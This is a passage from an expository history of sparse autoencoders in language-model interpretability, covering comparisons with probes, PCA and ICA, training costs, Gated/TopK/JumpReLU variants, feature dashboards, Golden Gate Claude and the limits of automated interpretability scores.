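The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so $p(x)$ can serve as the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels. The result is a linear probe, and $w$ is its direction for "harmful".

Training an SAE requires only unlabelled activations, as Cunningham and colleagues note. It produces thousands of unnamed directions, and someone then has to work out what each might stand for. *RAVEL* (2024), a comparison of interpretability methods, groups SAEs with PCA because neither produces features with obvious meanings. The researcher's expectations can still influence the features through the choice of training text. The SAE in *RAVEL* was trained on Wikipedia sentences chosen because they mentioned particular entities, so it was label-free only in a loose sense.

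The argument for working in this order is that researchers may not know what to look for. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of a small network he had studied that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). By inspecting its weights, he found that it used trigonometric identities and Fourier transforms. He had not expected this, and nobody would have prepared labelled examples of it. The same could be true of the properties that matter most for safety. Nanda doubts that a model must have one neat concept for "I'm lying to you right now", since deception might instead emerge from many simple rules of thumb. A probe for lying would be a poor way to discover those rules, but a method that lists whatever it finds might find some of them.

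### One expected concept, three latents

Bricken and colleagues, for example, had such a surprise when they saw feature splitting in base64 latents. The single base64 latent in their smallest SAE did not surprise them, because they had already found a base64 neuron in an earlier model. But the larger SAE had three, each active on only some base64 text, which looked like a bug at first.

Letters and digits have separate latents because of how the model's text is tokenized. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" is one token, never "8" followed by "9". A single-digit token in a base64 string is therefore a sign that the next character is not a digit. The digit latent's effect on the output fits this explanation, since it promotes digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

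The third latent, for encoded ASCII text, was harder to work out. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces encoded in base64. Base64 cuts data into groups of six bits and writes one character for each group. In ASCII, the standard numerical code for English text, a space is 00100000. Three spaces make 24 bits, which regroup as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, and base64 writes these as "ICAg". Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that most strongly activated each latent, and only the third latent's strings contained stretches of ASCII text.

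This is persuasive because anyone can check it by decoding the strings. A probe for base64 would have missed the distinction, since all three kinds of string would have had the same label. The label was also harder to define than it looked. The team's hand-written test for base64 correlated at only 0.38 with the letter latent, and they think this was mostly because the test also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate latent.

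The SAE separated the base64 strings into groups, but people who knew how base64 and tokenization work had to explain those groups. Their task was easier because the model had only one layer and base64 has exact rules. A surprising latent for some subtle kind of manipulation would be much harder to recognize, and there would be no equivalent of a base64 decoder to confirm the guess.

### PCA, ICA and the 2023 comparison

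PCA and ICA don't need labels either, so they could also reveal features that researchers didn't expect. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of values is least like a bell curve, because a mixture of many unrelated features tends to produce a bell curve, while a direction that follows one rare feature has values near zero on most tokens and occasionally very high ones.

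In their standard forms, PCA and ICA can't return more directions than the space has dimensions. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart, if one feature is present at a time, each equally often and at the same strength, the activations vary equally in every direction. PCA therefore can't distinguish $d_1$ from any other direction. ICA can use the shape of the data, but it still returns at most two directions, while an SAE can return all three. For someone who accepts the superposition hypothesis, this is a reason to prefer SAEs before running any experiment.

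Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretation to compare SAE features with directions found by other methods. They scored the interpretability of 150 directions from each method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The alternatives included PCA, ICA, random directions, and the residual stream's own dimensions, which are its equivalent of neurons. The SAE scored clearly higher than the alternatives only in the early layers. ICA was the best alternative and caught up by layer 4, while the residual stream's own dimensions were no easier to interpret than random directions.

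Scores for individual latents varied widely around the averages. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring of these responded to the number 5 and more weakly to personal names, so a latent with a fairly high score could still have more than one meaning.

The scoring method could also mislead. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum post from the same project in the summer of 2023, describes an early test in which SAE latents did no better on average than the residual stream's own dimensions. The test mixed passages that strongly activated a direction with random ones. Some directions stayed high throughout any passage full of numbers, so the description "numeric values" scored well by distinguishing those passages from the rest, without predicting which tokens mattered. When the researchers scored the two kinds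 of passage separately, the SAE scored higher on both. The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing a disappointing result. In the same post, PCA's first 30 or so directions in another part of the network were highly interpretable, while the remaining 2,000 were about as hard to interpret as neurons.

A second comparison with PCA didn't depend on descriptions. Pythia-410M completed sentences in which Alice gives a snack to someone named earlier. The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name, then copied the strengths of selected latents from that run into the original run. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions further towards the new name than copying the same number of PCA directions. Copying enough PCA directions could move the predictions all the way, but copying latents could not, because the SAE's reconstruction left out part of the activation.

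In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post announcing the paper, one of the researchers explained that they could not find a version of ICA that ran on graphics processors. They used a slower one, on 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs received. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that such implementations made ICA look worse than it is. On GPT-2 Small, ordinary ICA converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling every activation to the same length, and accepting a result once 95% of the directions had stabilized, raised this to 10. Their version predicted labelled concepts about as well as public SAEs did and better than PCA. Liu and Han are promoting their own tool, but they don't claim that it replaces SAEs, which they still recommend for finding a large number of fine-grained features. The 2023 result is therefore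 weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed at the time, because it compares them only with ICA as people could then run it.

### Why Anthropic chose a weaker algorithm

Classical dictionary learning is a closer alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's team chose SAEs over it partly because SAEs could handle more data, and the team judged that more training data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

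They also worried that a classical algorithm might be too strong. In the plane example, when the first two features are both present at strength 1, a one-step encoder returns only $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Matching pursuit, a classical method, works in rounds. It finds the direction that best matches the activation, here $d_1$ with a dot product of 0.5, and subtracts $0.5d_1$. What remains is $0.5d_1 + d_2$, whose best match is $d_2$ at 0.75. Further rounds bring the totals ever closer to the correct answer, $(1, 1, 0)$. A layer of a language model can't search in rounds like this. It multiplies, adds and applies a simple function such as ReLU, much as an SAE's encoder does. If only a repeated search can recover a feature, the model may be unable to use that feature, and finding it would teach a researcher nothing about the model's computation.

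This worry is sensible, but Bricken and colleagues did not show that the classical methods had this fault. An encoder limited to one step could also make the opposite error and miss features that the model does use, because a deep model can refine a reading over many layers.

Scale was easier to test. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster version of KSVD, a well-known algorithm from 2006. KSVD alternates between finding a sparse code for each activation, with the directions held fixed, and adjusting each direction to fit the activations whose codes include it. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the work compares this to k-means clustering, except that an activation can belong to several clusters at once. By splitting the work into batches and running many updates in parallel, the new version learned 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B in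 about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the old version would have taken more than 30 days.

They then ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. Except on automated interpretation, DB-KSVD beat the original type of SAE on nearly everything and was broadly level with newer types. They suspect that near-duplicate directions in its dictionary lowered its automated interpretation scores. On an image model, it scored slightly higher than an SAE on automated interpretation and reconstruction, but lower on predicting known concepts.

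Valentin and colleagues conclude that classical methods can reach the necessary size and that SAEs had already been finding good solutions. Anthropic's choice in 2023 still looks reasonable, since the fast version did not exist then and is more complicated to program. The result only partly resolves the point about scale, because Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activations, about 3,000 times fewer than Anthropic, although they saw no further gains on their measures from adding more. The worry about excessive strength remains open, because similar benchmark scores don't show whether the model can use the directions that either method finds.

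### What the missing labels cost

A probe is trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas an SAE is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so its closest latent may point somewhat away from the direction a user wants. Nanda expects these methods to give only "noisy partial approximations" to a model's list of concepts. He said a latent for refusal might be good enough to predict whether the model will refuse, but would introduce errors into more delicate work.

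An SAE can also miss concepts altogether. The announcement of the Pythia paper has a section titled "Did We Find All the Features?", and the answer is "No." When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The increase shows that the reconstructions lost something important, but not what they lost. If no latent responds to deception, a researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it.

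The hardest problem is checking the features an SAE finds, because there are no labels to test them against. With a probe, an engineer can use held-out labelled examples to test it and choose its settings. Cunningham and colleagues varied the SAE's sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single right way to divide up the activations.

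Mathematics offers only limited reassurance. Valentin and colleagues cite a condition under which a sparse code is guaranteed to be unique, even for someone who already knows all the directions:

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of features present at once, and $\mu$ is the largest absolute dot product between any two directions. In the plane example $\mu = 0.5$, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so with a very large dictionary $\mu$ can't be much below $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, which limits the guarantee to 24 features per token. Recovery may still work beyond that limit, but it isn't guaranteed. An SAE also has to learn the directions.

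Researchers often evaluate SAEs with labelled concepts because there is no known set of correct features to compare against. One of the SAEBench tests, for example, measures how well latents predict a set of predefined concepts. Such a test is useful, but it covers only concepts somebody had already thought of, so it doesn't test the main argument for SAEs, which is that they can find concepts nobody had specified. Reliable labels can also be hard to get. To train a probe for lying, someone has to know when the model is lying and when it is merely mistaken, and Nanda lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

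### Other methods needed no labels either

SAEs do not need labels, which helps explain why people who wanted to discover unknown features chose them over probes, but not why they passed over older label-free methods. The superposition hypothesis counts against each of those methods. Ordinary k-means clustering puts each activation in one group, so it would need a separate group for every combination of features. PCA and ICA return too few directions if superposition is real. The absence of labels therefore explains the choice of SAEs better when combined with the superposition hypothesis than it does alone.

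The early evidence also favoured sparse autoencoders, but it was too limited to justify abandoning the alternatives. In the comments under the 2023 announcement, a reader was tempted to have an undergraduate work on independent component analysis (ICA). One of the researchers replied that a faster version of ICA might beat their baseline and that he would like to see someone build it. Liu and Han published a faster version in June 2026.

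## Low cost of entry on small models

Unlike ICA on large datasets, SAEs needed no new software in 2023, because standard deep-learning tools could train one on a single graphics processor.

### The price of a first SAE

GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions. An SAE with 24,576 latents therefore has 768 × 24,576 weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder:

$$2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}$$

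Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For 300 million tokens, that comes to

$$6 \times (37.7 \times 10^{6}) \times (300 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, or about eleven minutes on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ a second. Running GPT-2 to produce the activations costs almost as much again. Its twelve layers hold about 85 million weights, and a forward run takes two operations per weight per token, so the total is about $5.1 \times 10^{16}$ for the last layer and less for earlier ones.

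*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes 12 released SAEs that match these settings, each trained on 300 million tokens of web text with 32 latents for every dimension. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, lists 24,576 latents for each. A single SAE took about three hours to train, roughly nine times the estimate of twenty minutes. Processors rarely run at full speed, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the time is usually spent generating activations or reading them from disk.

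A week earlier, Bloom had trained an SAE with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens in 20 hours, which he thought might cost about $10 on an A6000 graphics card. At that rate, each three-hour run would cost about $1.50, and all 12 would cost less than $20.

Bloom first credited much of the saving to "ghost gradients", a technique that Anthropic's team had published in January 2024. Dead latents never activate and so receive no training signal, and the technique pushes them towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. The day after he posted, a reader pointed out a mistake in his implementation. Bloom ran more experiments and concluded that the SAEs were still quite good, and that using fewer latents had itself reduced the number of dead ones. Training half as many latents on three tenths as many tokens takes 6.7 times less arithmetic, which accounts for the whole speed-up from 20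 hours to 3. With runs this short, a trainee could quickly redo an experiment after learning of a mistake.

### Advice, code and ready-trained SAEs

Low computing costs don't help much if training keeps failing. Bloom wrote that it had felt like "a bit of an art form" to avoid dead latents without getting dense ones, which are active on a large share of tokens and seem hard to interpret. A weaker sparsity penalty kills fewer latents but leaves more dense ones. He also found it helpful to follow advice to raise the learning rate gradually at the start and to initialize the decoder's offset near the middle of the activations.

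Advice on training sparse autoencoders didn't always work for other teams. In its 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team reported that ghost gradients did worse than the older method of periodically resetting dead latents, although a modified version of ghost gradients was competitive. The team also tried some of the tips Anthropic published in February and adopted one of them. Even so, newcomers could start from settings that had worked for someone else.

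They could also start from someone else's code. Bloom published his training code with a tutorial and suggestions for first projects, such as studying which latents tend to be active together. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is a library with tutorials on loading, analysing and training SAEs, which open in Colab, a service that runs code in a web browser. The page *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers SAEs that somebody trained on 1 billion tokens each using Nanda's replication code from October 2023.

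By the spring of 2024, beginners could use SAEs that others had already trained. Neuronpedia's list of SAEs for GPT-2 Small begins with Bloom's in February 2024, followed by a set for the attention layers in March, one from Apollo Research in May, and OpenAI's in June. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, trainees on the MATS programme reported early results for attention layers and said they were optimistic about scaling further because they hadn't needed much trial and error.

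It is much harder to find out how many people used these resources. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the page for Bloom's files, states that the site does not track their downloads. Nous Research's *稀疏自编码器训练*, an undated guide to SAELens for AI agents, reports that the library has more than 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star may come from someone who never ran the code. The dates show that the tools were available, but there is no similar evidence of how many researchers would not have taken up sparse autoencoders without them.

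### A number to improve

SAEs also gave researchers a measurable target. Every trained SAE has an L0 and a reconstruction error. Raising the sparsity penalty lowers the L0 but increases the error, so training several SAEs with different penalties traces out a curve. Researchers call a new method a Pareto improvement if it has a lower error than the old one at every L0. A small team can train two sets of SAEs, plot both curves and get a clear result without first settling what a feature is.

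Many papers measured the effect of the error on the language model instead of the error itself. A common score is the "loss recovered":

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

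This score can make an SAE look better than it is. The baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which ruins the model, so almost anything is better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, that scored 98.2%. But with the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Nanda also criticized such scores, telling 80,000 Hours that a figure such as 90% is "kind of meaningless" because nobody knows what score a task like preventing deception would require.

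### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

Three papers published between April and July 2024 improved the curve by changing how an SAE decides which latents are active. They were trying to solve a problem with ReLU, which keeps every positive reading. Suppose the encoder gives a latent a reading of 0.3 when its feature is absent and 2 when the feature is present. With ReLU, the latent is active in both cases. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.3 removes the false activations but also reduces the correct reading from 2 to 1.7. The L1 penalty pushes readings down in this way, which is the shrinkage described earlier.

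Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in April, make the two decisions separately:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i(x)) & \text{if } g_i(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate $g_i$ determines whether latent $i$ is active, and $m_i$ estimates its strength. The two share most of their weights. The penalty applies only to the gate, so the gate can reject the reading of 0.3 while the strength stays at 2. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as the original SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the original SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

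OpenAI's TopK SAE, from June, removes the penalty. It keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains only on reconstruction error. Researchers can choose the L0 directly instead of searching for the penalty that produces it, which Gao and colleagues say makes comparisons simpler and experiments faster. In a test with 32,768 latents, TopK's curve was better than the original SAE's and comparable to the Gated SAE's. Its advantage over the original grew as the SAEs got larger. Its weakness is that it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however much or little the model is representing there.

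JumpReLU SAEs, from July, give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged and all others become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the made-up latent gives 0 when its feature is absent and 2 when it is present. The loss charges for the number of active latents, whatever their strengths:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

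Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. It is hard to train on because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves it the same, which gives the training process no gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this problem by considering the average over many activations. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off wherever its reading was only just above the old threshold. Each time this happens, it lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but may make the reconstruction worse. They estimate this trade-off from readings in a narrow window around the threshold and adjust the threshold accordingly.

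On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity. They at least matched TopK SAEs and often did slightly better. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, calls JumpReLU a "slight" improvement over other approaches. The largest gain that these papers report as a single figure therefore came from the first change, in April.

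The latents did not become noticeably easier to interpret. A small blind study with human raters could not establish whether Gated latents were more or less interpretable than the original kind. The JumpReLU paper found that randomly chosen latents from all three newer types were about equally interpretable. These results fit the papers' aim of improving reconstruction without making latents harder to interpret, but they don't show whether better reconstruction also means truer features.

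Gao and colleagues warned at the time that improving the curve was not the end goal. In their example, an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active on each token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how those activations are organized.

Nanda was harsher about his own team's work in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He called the metrics of early 2024 "pretty mediocre", but said they gave the team a number it could try to improve. "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024," he said. The Gated SAE paper, which he co-wrote, dates from that period. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also say that most earlier work judged progress by measures of unclear practical relevance, but Nanda co-wrote that paper too, so it is not independent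 support.

Nanda may be a little too hard on this work. If his team had moved on to practical tests with the original SAEs and found them disappointing, anyone could have blamed shrinkage. The better SAEs made later failures harder to explain away. But fixing shrinkage didn't require months of competition over small differences, and his account suggests that researchers kept pursuing a measurable target while they put off asking what SAEs were for.

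### The cost on larger models

The leading laboratories were spending well over $1.50 per SAE. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, about 27 times as many as Bloom, for a layer of only 512 neurons. By the same arithmetic, their SAE with 4,096 latents took about three times as many operations as one of Bloom's, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, took about 95 times as many.

Training compute rises quickly with size. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 Small, the number of training tokens an SAE needs grows as roughly the 0.6 power of its number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore roughly triples the training compute ($2^{1.6} \approx 3$). Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. For GPT-4, they trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens.

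Gemma Scope gives the clearest account of the compute needed to train SAEs. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 940 million weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, more than 600 times as many as one of Bloom's SAEs took. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight Google TPU chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of that size in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, processing 8 billion activations takes about a day, not counting the time to generate them.

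Storage was another obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues used about 110 terabytes to save 8 billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They saved everything so that they could retrain SAEs at will, since reading from disk took much less compute than running Gemma again. Bloom kept only about 500,000 activations at a time and refilled the store as he went, which takes about 1.5 gigabytes.

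The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes) and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, an unusually large amount for an interpretability project. The 20% figure comes from the paper Nanda co-wrote and is more reliable than the estimate he gave 80,000 Hours from memory, which was "about as much compute" as GPT-3.

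Lieberum and colleagues write that the cost of training a full set of SAEs limits research outside industry, and that linear probes and steering vectors are far less expensive. But Google DeepMind's spending made large models cheap for other researchers to study, because they could download the trained SAEs. Google DeepMind released another set, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

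### Who came because it was cheap

Quick, inexpensive experiments on small models can explain why many students, trainees and part-time researchers were able to try SAEs. Bloom and the trainees who worked on attention layers belonged to the same MATS cohort. For people with a few months and a small grant, it matters a great deal whether an experiment takes an afternoon or a month. Such experiments can also explain why some of them kept working on the method, since small improvements to the curve made manageable projects.

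Low cost doesn't explain why researchers chose SAEs over probes, which were even cheaper. Bloom gave two reasons for his excitement about SAEs, both unrelated to cost. He thought a method that didn't need labels might work even if researchers were wrong about how models think. As a former computational biologist, he also compared SAEs to DNA sequencing.

Low cost also doesn't explain the laboratories' decisions, since they chose the expensive version. The timing doesn't fit well either. GPT-2 Small had been public since 2019, so a small SAE was already affordable during the lull after Conjecture's report. Most of the shared code and ready-trained SAEs appeared only after the two papers of autumn 2023 had attracted attention. They probably helped turn that attention into experiments, and so keep the number of posts rising through 2024.

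## Feature dashboards and public demonstrations

People could look at what an SAE had learned without understanding how it was trained. Researchers usually do this with a feature dashboard, a web page showing the texts that activate one latent and the output tokens it promotes. Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for the latents of 90 SAEs alongside their October 2023 paper. Anthropic staff had already helped explore the latents at a "Feature Party".

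### One latent, panel by panel

One panel of the dashboard for the Arabic script latent, for example, lists the texts on which the latent is most active. Each excerpt shows a token with four tokens on either side, and a coloured background marks where the latent is active. The excerpts are in Arabic script, so a reader can quickly guess a label. The guess may still be wrong, because many polysemantic neurons also seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations.

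Another panel therefore samples texts from lower ranges of activation. Most of the Arabic latent's weakest activations are on text that isn't Arabic. This panel can reveal a second meaning, but it can't show whether the weak activations are noise, correct detections, or the result of the latent's direction being at a slight angle to the one the model uses. For example, the team's automatic test for a DNA latent accepted only strings of A, T, C and G, and it seemed to show many errors at low activations. When the team read a sample of the disagreements, all but two were DNA written with spaces or other characters that the test rejected.

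A histogram shows how often each strength of activation occurs, which helps a reader judge whether the tidy examples are typical, but it doesn't show what the text in each bar is about. For the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues could colour each bar by its share of Arabic text, because Arabic letters have their own ranges of character codes. They chose this latent partly because such a test was easy to write. A test for text about fantasy games, another topic they found, would be much harder to write.

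The last panel lists the output tokens that the latent makes more likely. Leaving aside a normalization step, the score for token $t$ is

$$s_i(t) \approx u_t^{T} W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $W_{\text{out}}$ carries the neurons' activity into the residual stream, and $u_t$ is the direction that the model reads as "predict $t$ next". For the Arabic latent, most tokens score near zero, and a small separate group with high scores consists mainly of Arabic characters and pieces of them.

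The list of tokens a latent promotes is the strongest evidence on the page, because SAE training never uses the model's outputs. A latent could track Arabic simply because the training text contains Arabic, but then there would be no reason to expect it to promote Arabic tokens. The scores don't show how much the latent affects the model's predictions, since other parts of the model may already have made those tokens very unlikely. To check, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent from the activations and ran the rest of the model, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The list is also more reliable in a one-layer model than in a deeper one, where later layers can change a latent's effect.

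None of these panels shows texts on which the latent should be active but isn't. The team had to look at Arabic text where the latent was inactive to discover that it doesn't activate on the prefix "al-". They also published a view that shows every latent active on each token of a text, but only for 25 texts.

### Neuronpedia and Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's dashboards covered its own one-layer models. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Bloom's SAEs, offered similar pages for models that anyone could download, such as GPT-2 Small and later Gemma 2. Nanda recommended Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope demonstration to 80,000 Hours listeners who wanted to see SAEs for themselves. Visitors can see which latents are active on a text, then turn them up or down and watch the model's output change.

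In May 2024, days after publishing *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up the strength of a latent that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird" after it suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican.

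agarriga mentions the demonstration in his account of how SAEs became popular. It can't have started the rise, which was well under way by early 2024, but it may have helped to sustain it, since the busiest quarter on LessWrong came just afterwards.

### Why a few examples persuade

Anyone can check an example on a dashboard in seconds, and the example can look like overwhelming evidence. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so if a dashboard shows ten tokens that activate a latent and all are Arabic, the chance of drawing such a set at random is $0.0013^{10}$, or roughly 1 in $10^{29}$. That rules out luck, but the latent might still reflect a pattern in the text that has little to do with what the model learned, or it might be one of a few readable latents among many unreadable ones.

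Readers also tend to see the best cases first. If only 1% of an SAE's 100,000 latents were readable, a team would still have 1,000 good examples to choose from. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the latents they studied in detail, and their website let readers browse the rest in random order. A public demonstration of a single latent gives readers no way to check whether that latent is typical.

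Although Nanda says he loves Golden Gate Claude, he told 80,000 Hours that people saw only "the big flashy demo", and that for all they knew, it might have been impossible to make a Statue of Liberty Claude. He also thought that a few cases where an SAE seems to help could not settle whether the field should invest heavily in SAEs.

The demonstration also lacked a baseline. Anthropic stressed that it had produced the behaviour without further training or a system prompt, meaning extra instructions attached to every conversation. But the announcement doesn't say whether a system prompt telling Claude to talk constantly about the bridge would have worked as well, which anyone judging whether SAEs were useful would want to know. This comparison matters less if the aim was only to show that the latent affects what the model writes, which the demonstration did show.

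### Blind ratings of latents and neurons

To find out how readable a typical latent was, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. He gave each range up to 14 points, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the promoted output tokens. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

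The only rater, Jermyn, had helped write the scoring rules and belonged to the team whose method he was judging. Latents are active much more rarely than neurons, so he may sometimes have been able to tell which he was rating. The team also left out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active. These problems seem too small to explain a gap of 12 points, so the ratings are good evidence that latents were easier to read than neurons. They don't show that latents were easier to read than directions from ICA, which Jermyn did not rate.

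### Automated interpretation

Rating by hand was slow, so the team also used Anthropic's model Claude 2, adapting a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons:

1. Researchers collect 49 short texts and record the latent's activity on each token as a whole number from 0 to 9. The texts include strong, weak and zero activations. Some contain a token that strongly activates the latent, but in a different context.
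2. Claude reads these texts, along with the output tokens that the latent promotes, and writes a short description of the latent.
3. In a new conversation, Claude receives the description and 60 unseen texts of nine tokens each, and predicts the latent's activity on every token.
4. The score is the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the real values. It is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

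Latents scored significantly higher than neurons. The descriptions also helped Claude recognize the output tokens that a latent promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The choice of test texts matters a great deal. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active on an average of only 0.05 out of 540 random tokens. A random test would almost never include what the description is about, so predicting zero everywhere would nearly always be right. Testing only on the strongest examples and random text can reward vague descriptions, as in the Pythia project's early test. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation to avoid both problems.

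### Random networks also score well

A high automated interpretability score means that a description fits a latent, but not necessarily that the latent reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this by training SAEs on randomly initialized transformers, which had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

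They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another version used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they ran a trained model on random noise in place of each token's usual embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. A language model reads texts with certain tokens marked and uses the latent's description to judge whether the latent is active on those tokens.

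For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks scored relatively low for small models such as Pythia-70M, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The most likely reason is that many latents in random networks are very simple. Even a random network gives a word the same embedding every time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can describe the latent perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents in later layers were still active on only one or a few tokens. The researchers caution that this spread is not a direct measure of abstractness.

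Bricken and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer, trained an SAE on the result, and found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". According to an appendix to their paper, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median automated score for activations than the real model's. Heap and colleagues say the automated scores told the two models apart in this test, but that is true only of the scores for predictions about output tokens. Jermyn's ratings also favoured the real model. When Bricken and colleagues excluded the single-token latents, the real model's latents scored higher on activations too, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. Researchers who took up SAEs in the autumn of 2023 could therefore have known that the scores were unreliable and that excluding single-token latents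 made them more informative.

Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also suggest that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. But they object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found what a model learned, and they want researchers to routinely compare SAEs with random baselines.

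agarriga replies that the result mostly shows how poor automated interpretation still is, and he expects it to get better as language models write more specific descriptions. He is probably right that the scoring is at fault, and the paper's new title also puts the blame there. But better descriptions would not fix this particular fault, because the description of a single-token latent is already accurate. The reply also weakens the case for SAEs in another way. If the scores are unreliable, anyone who relied on high scores as evidence that latents matched the model's features had less evidence than they thought.

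### Missed texts and frequent latents

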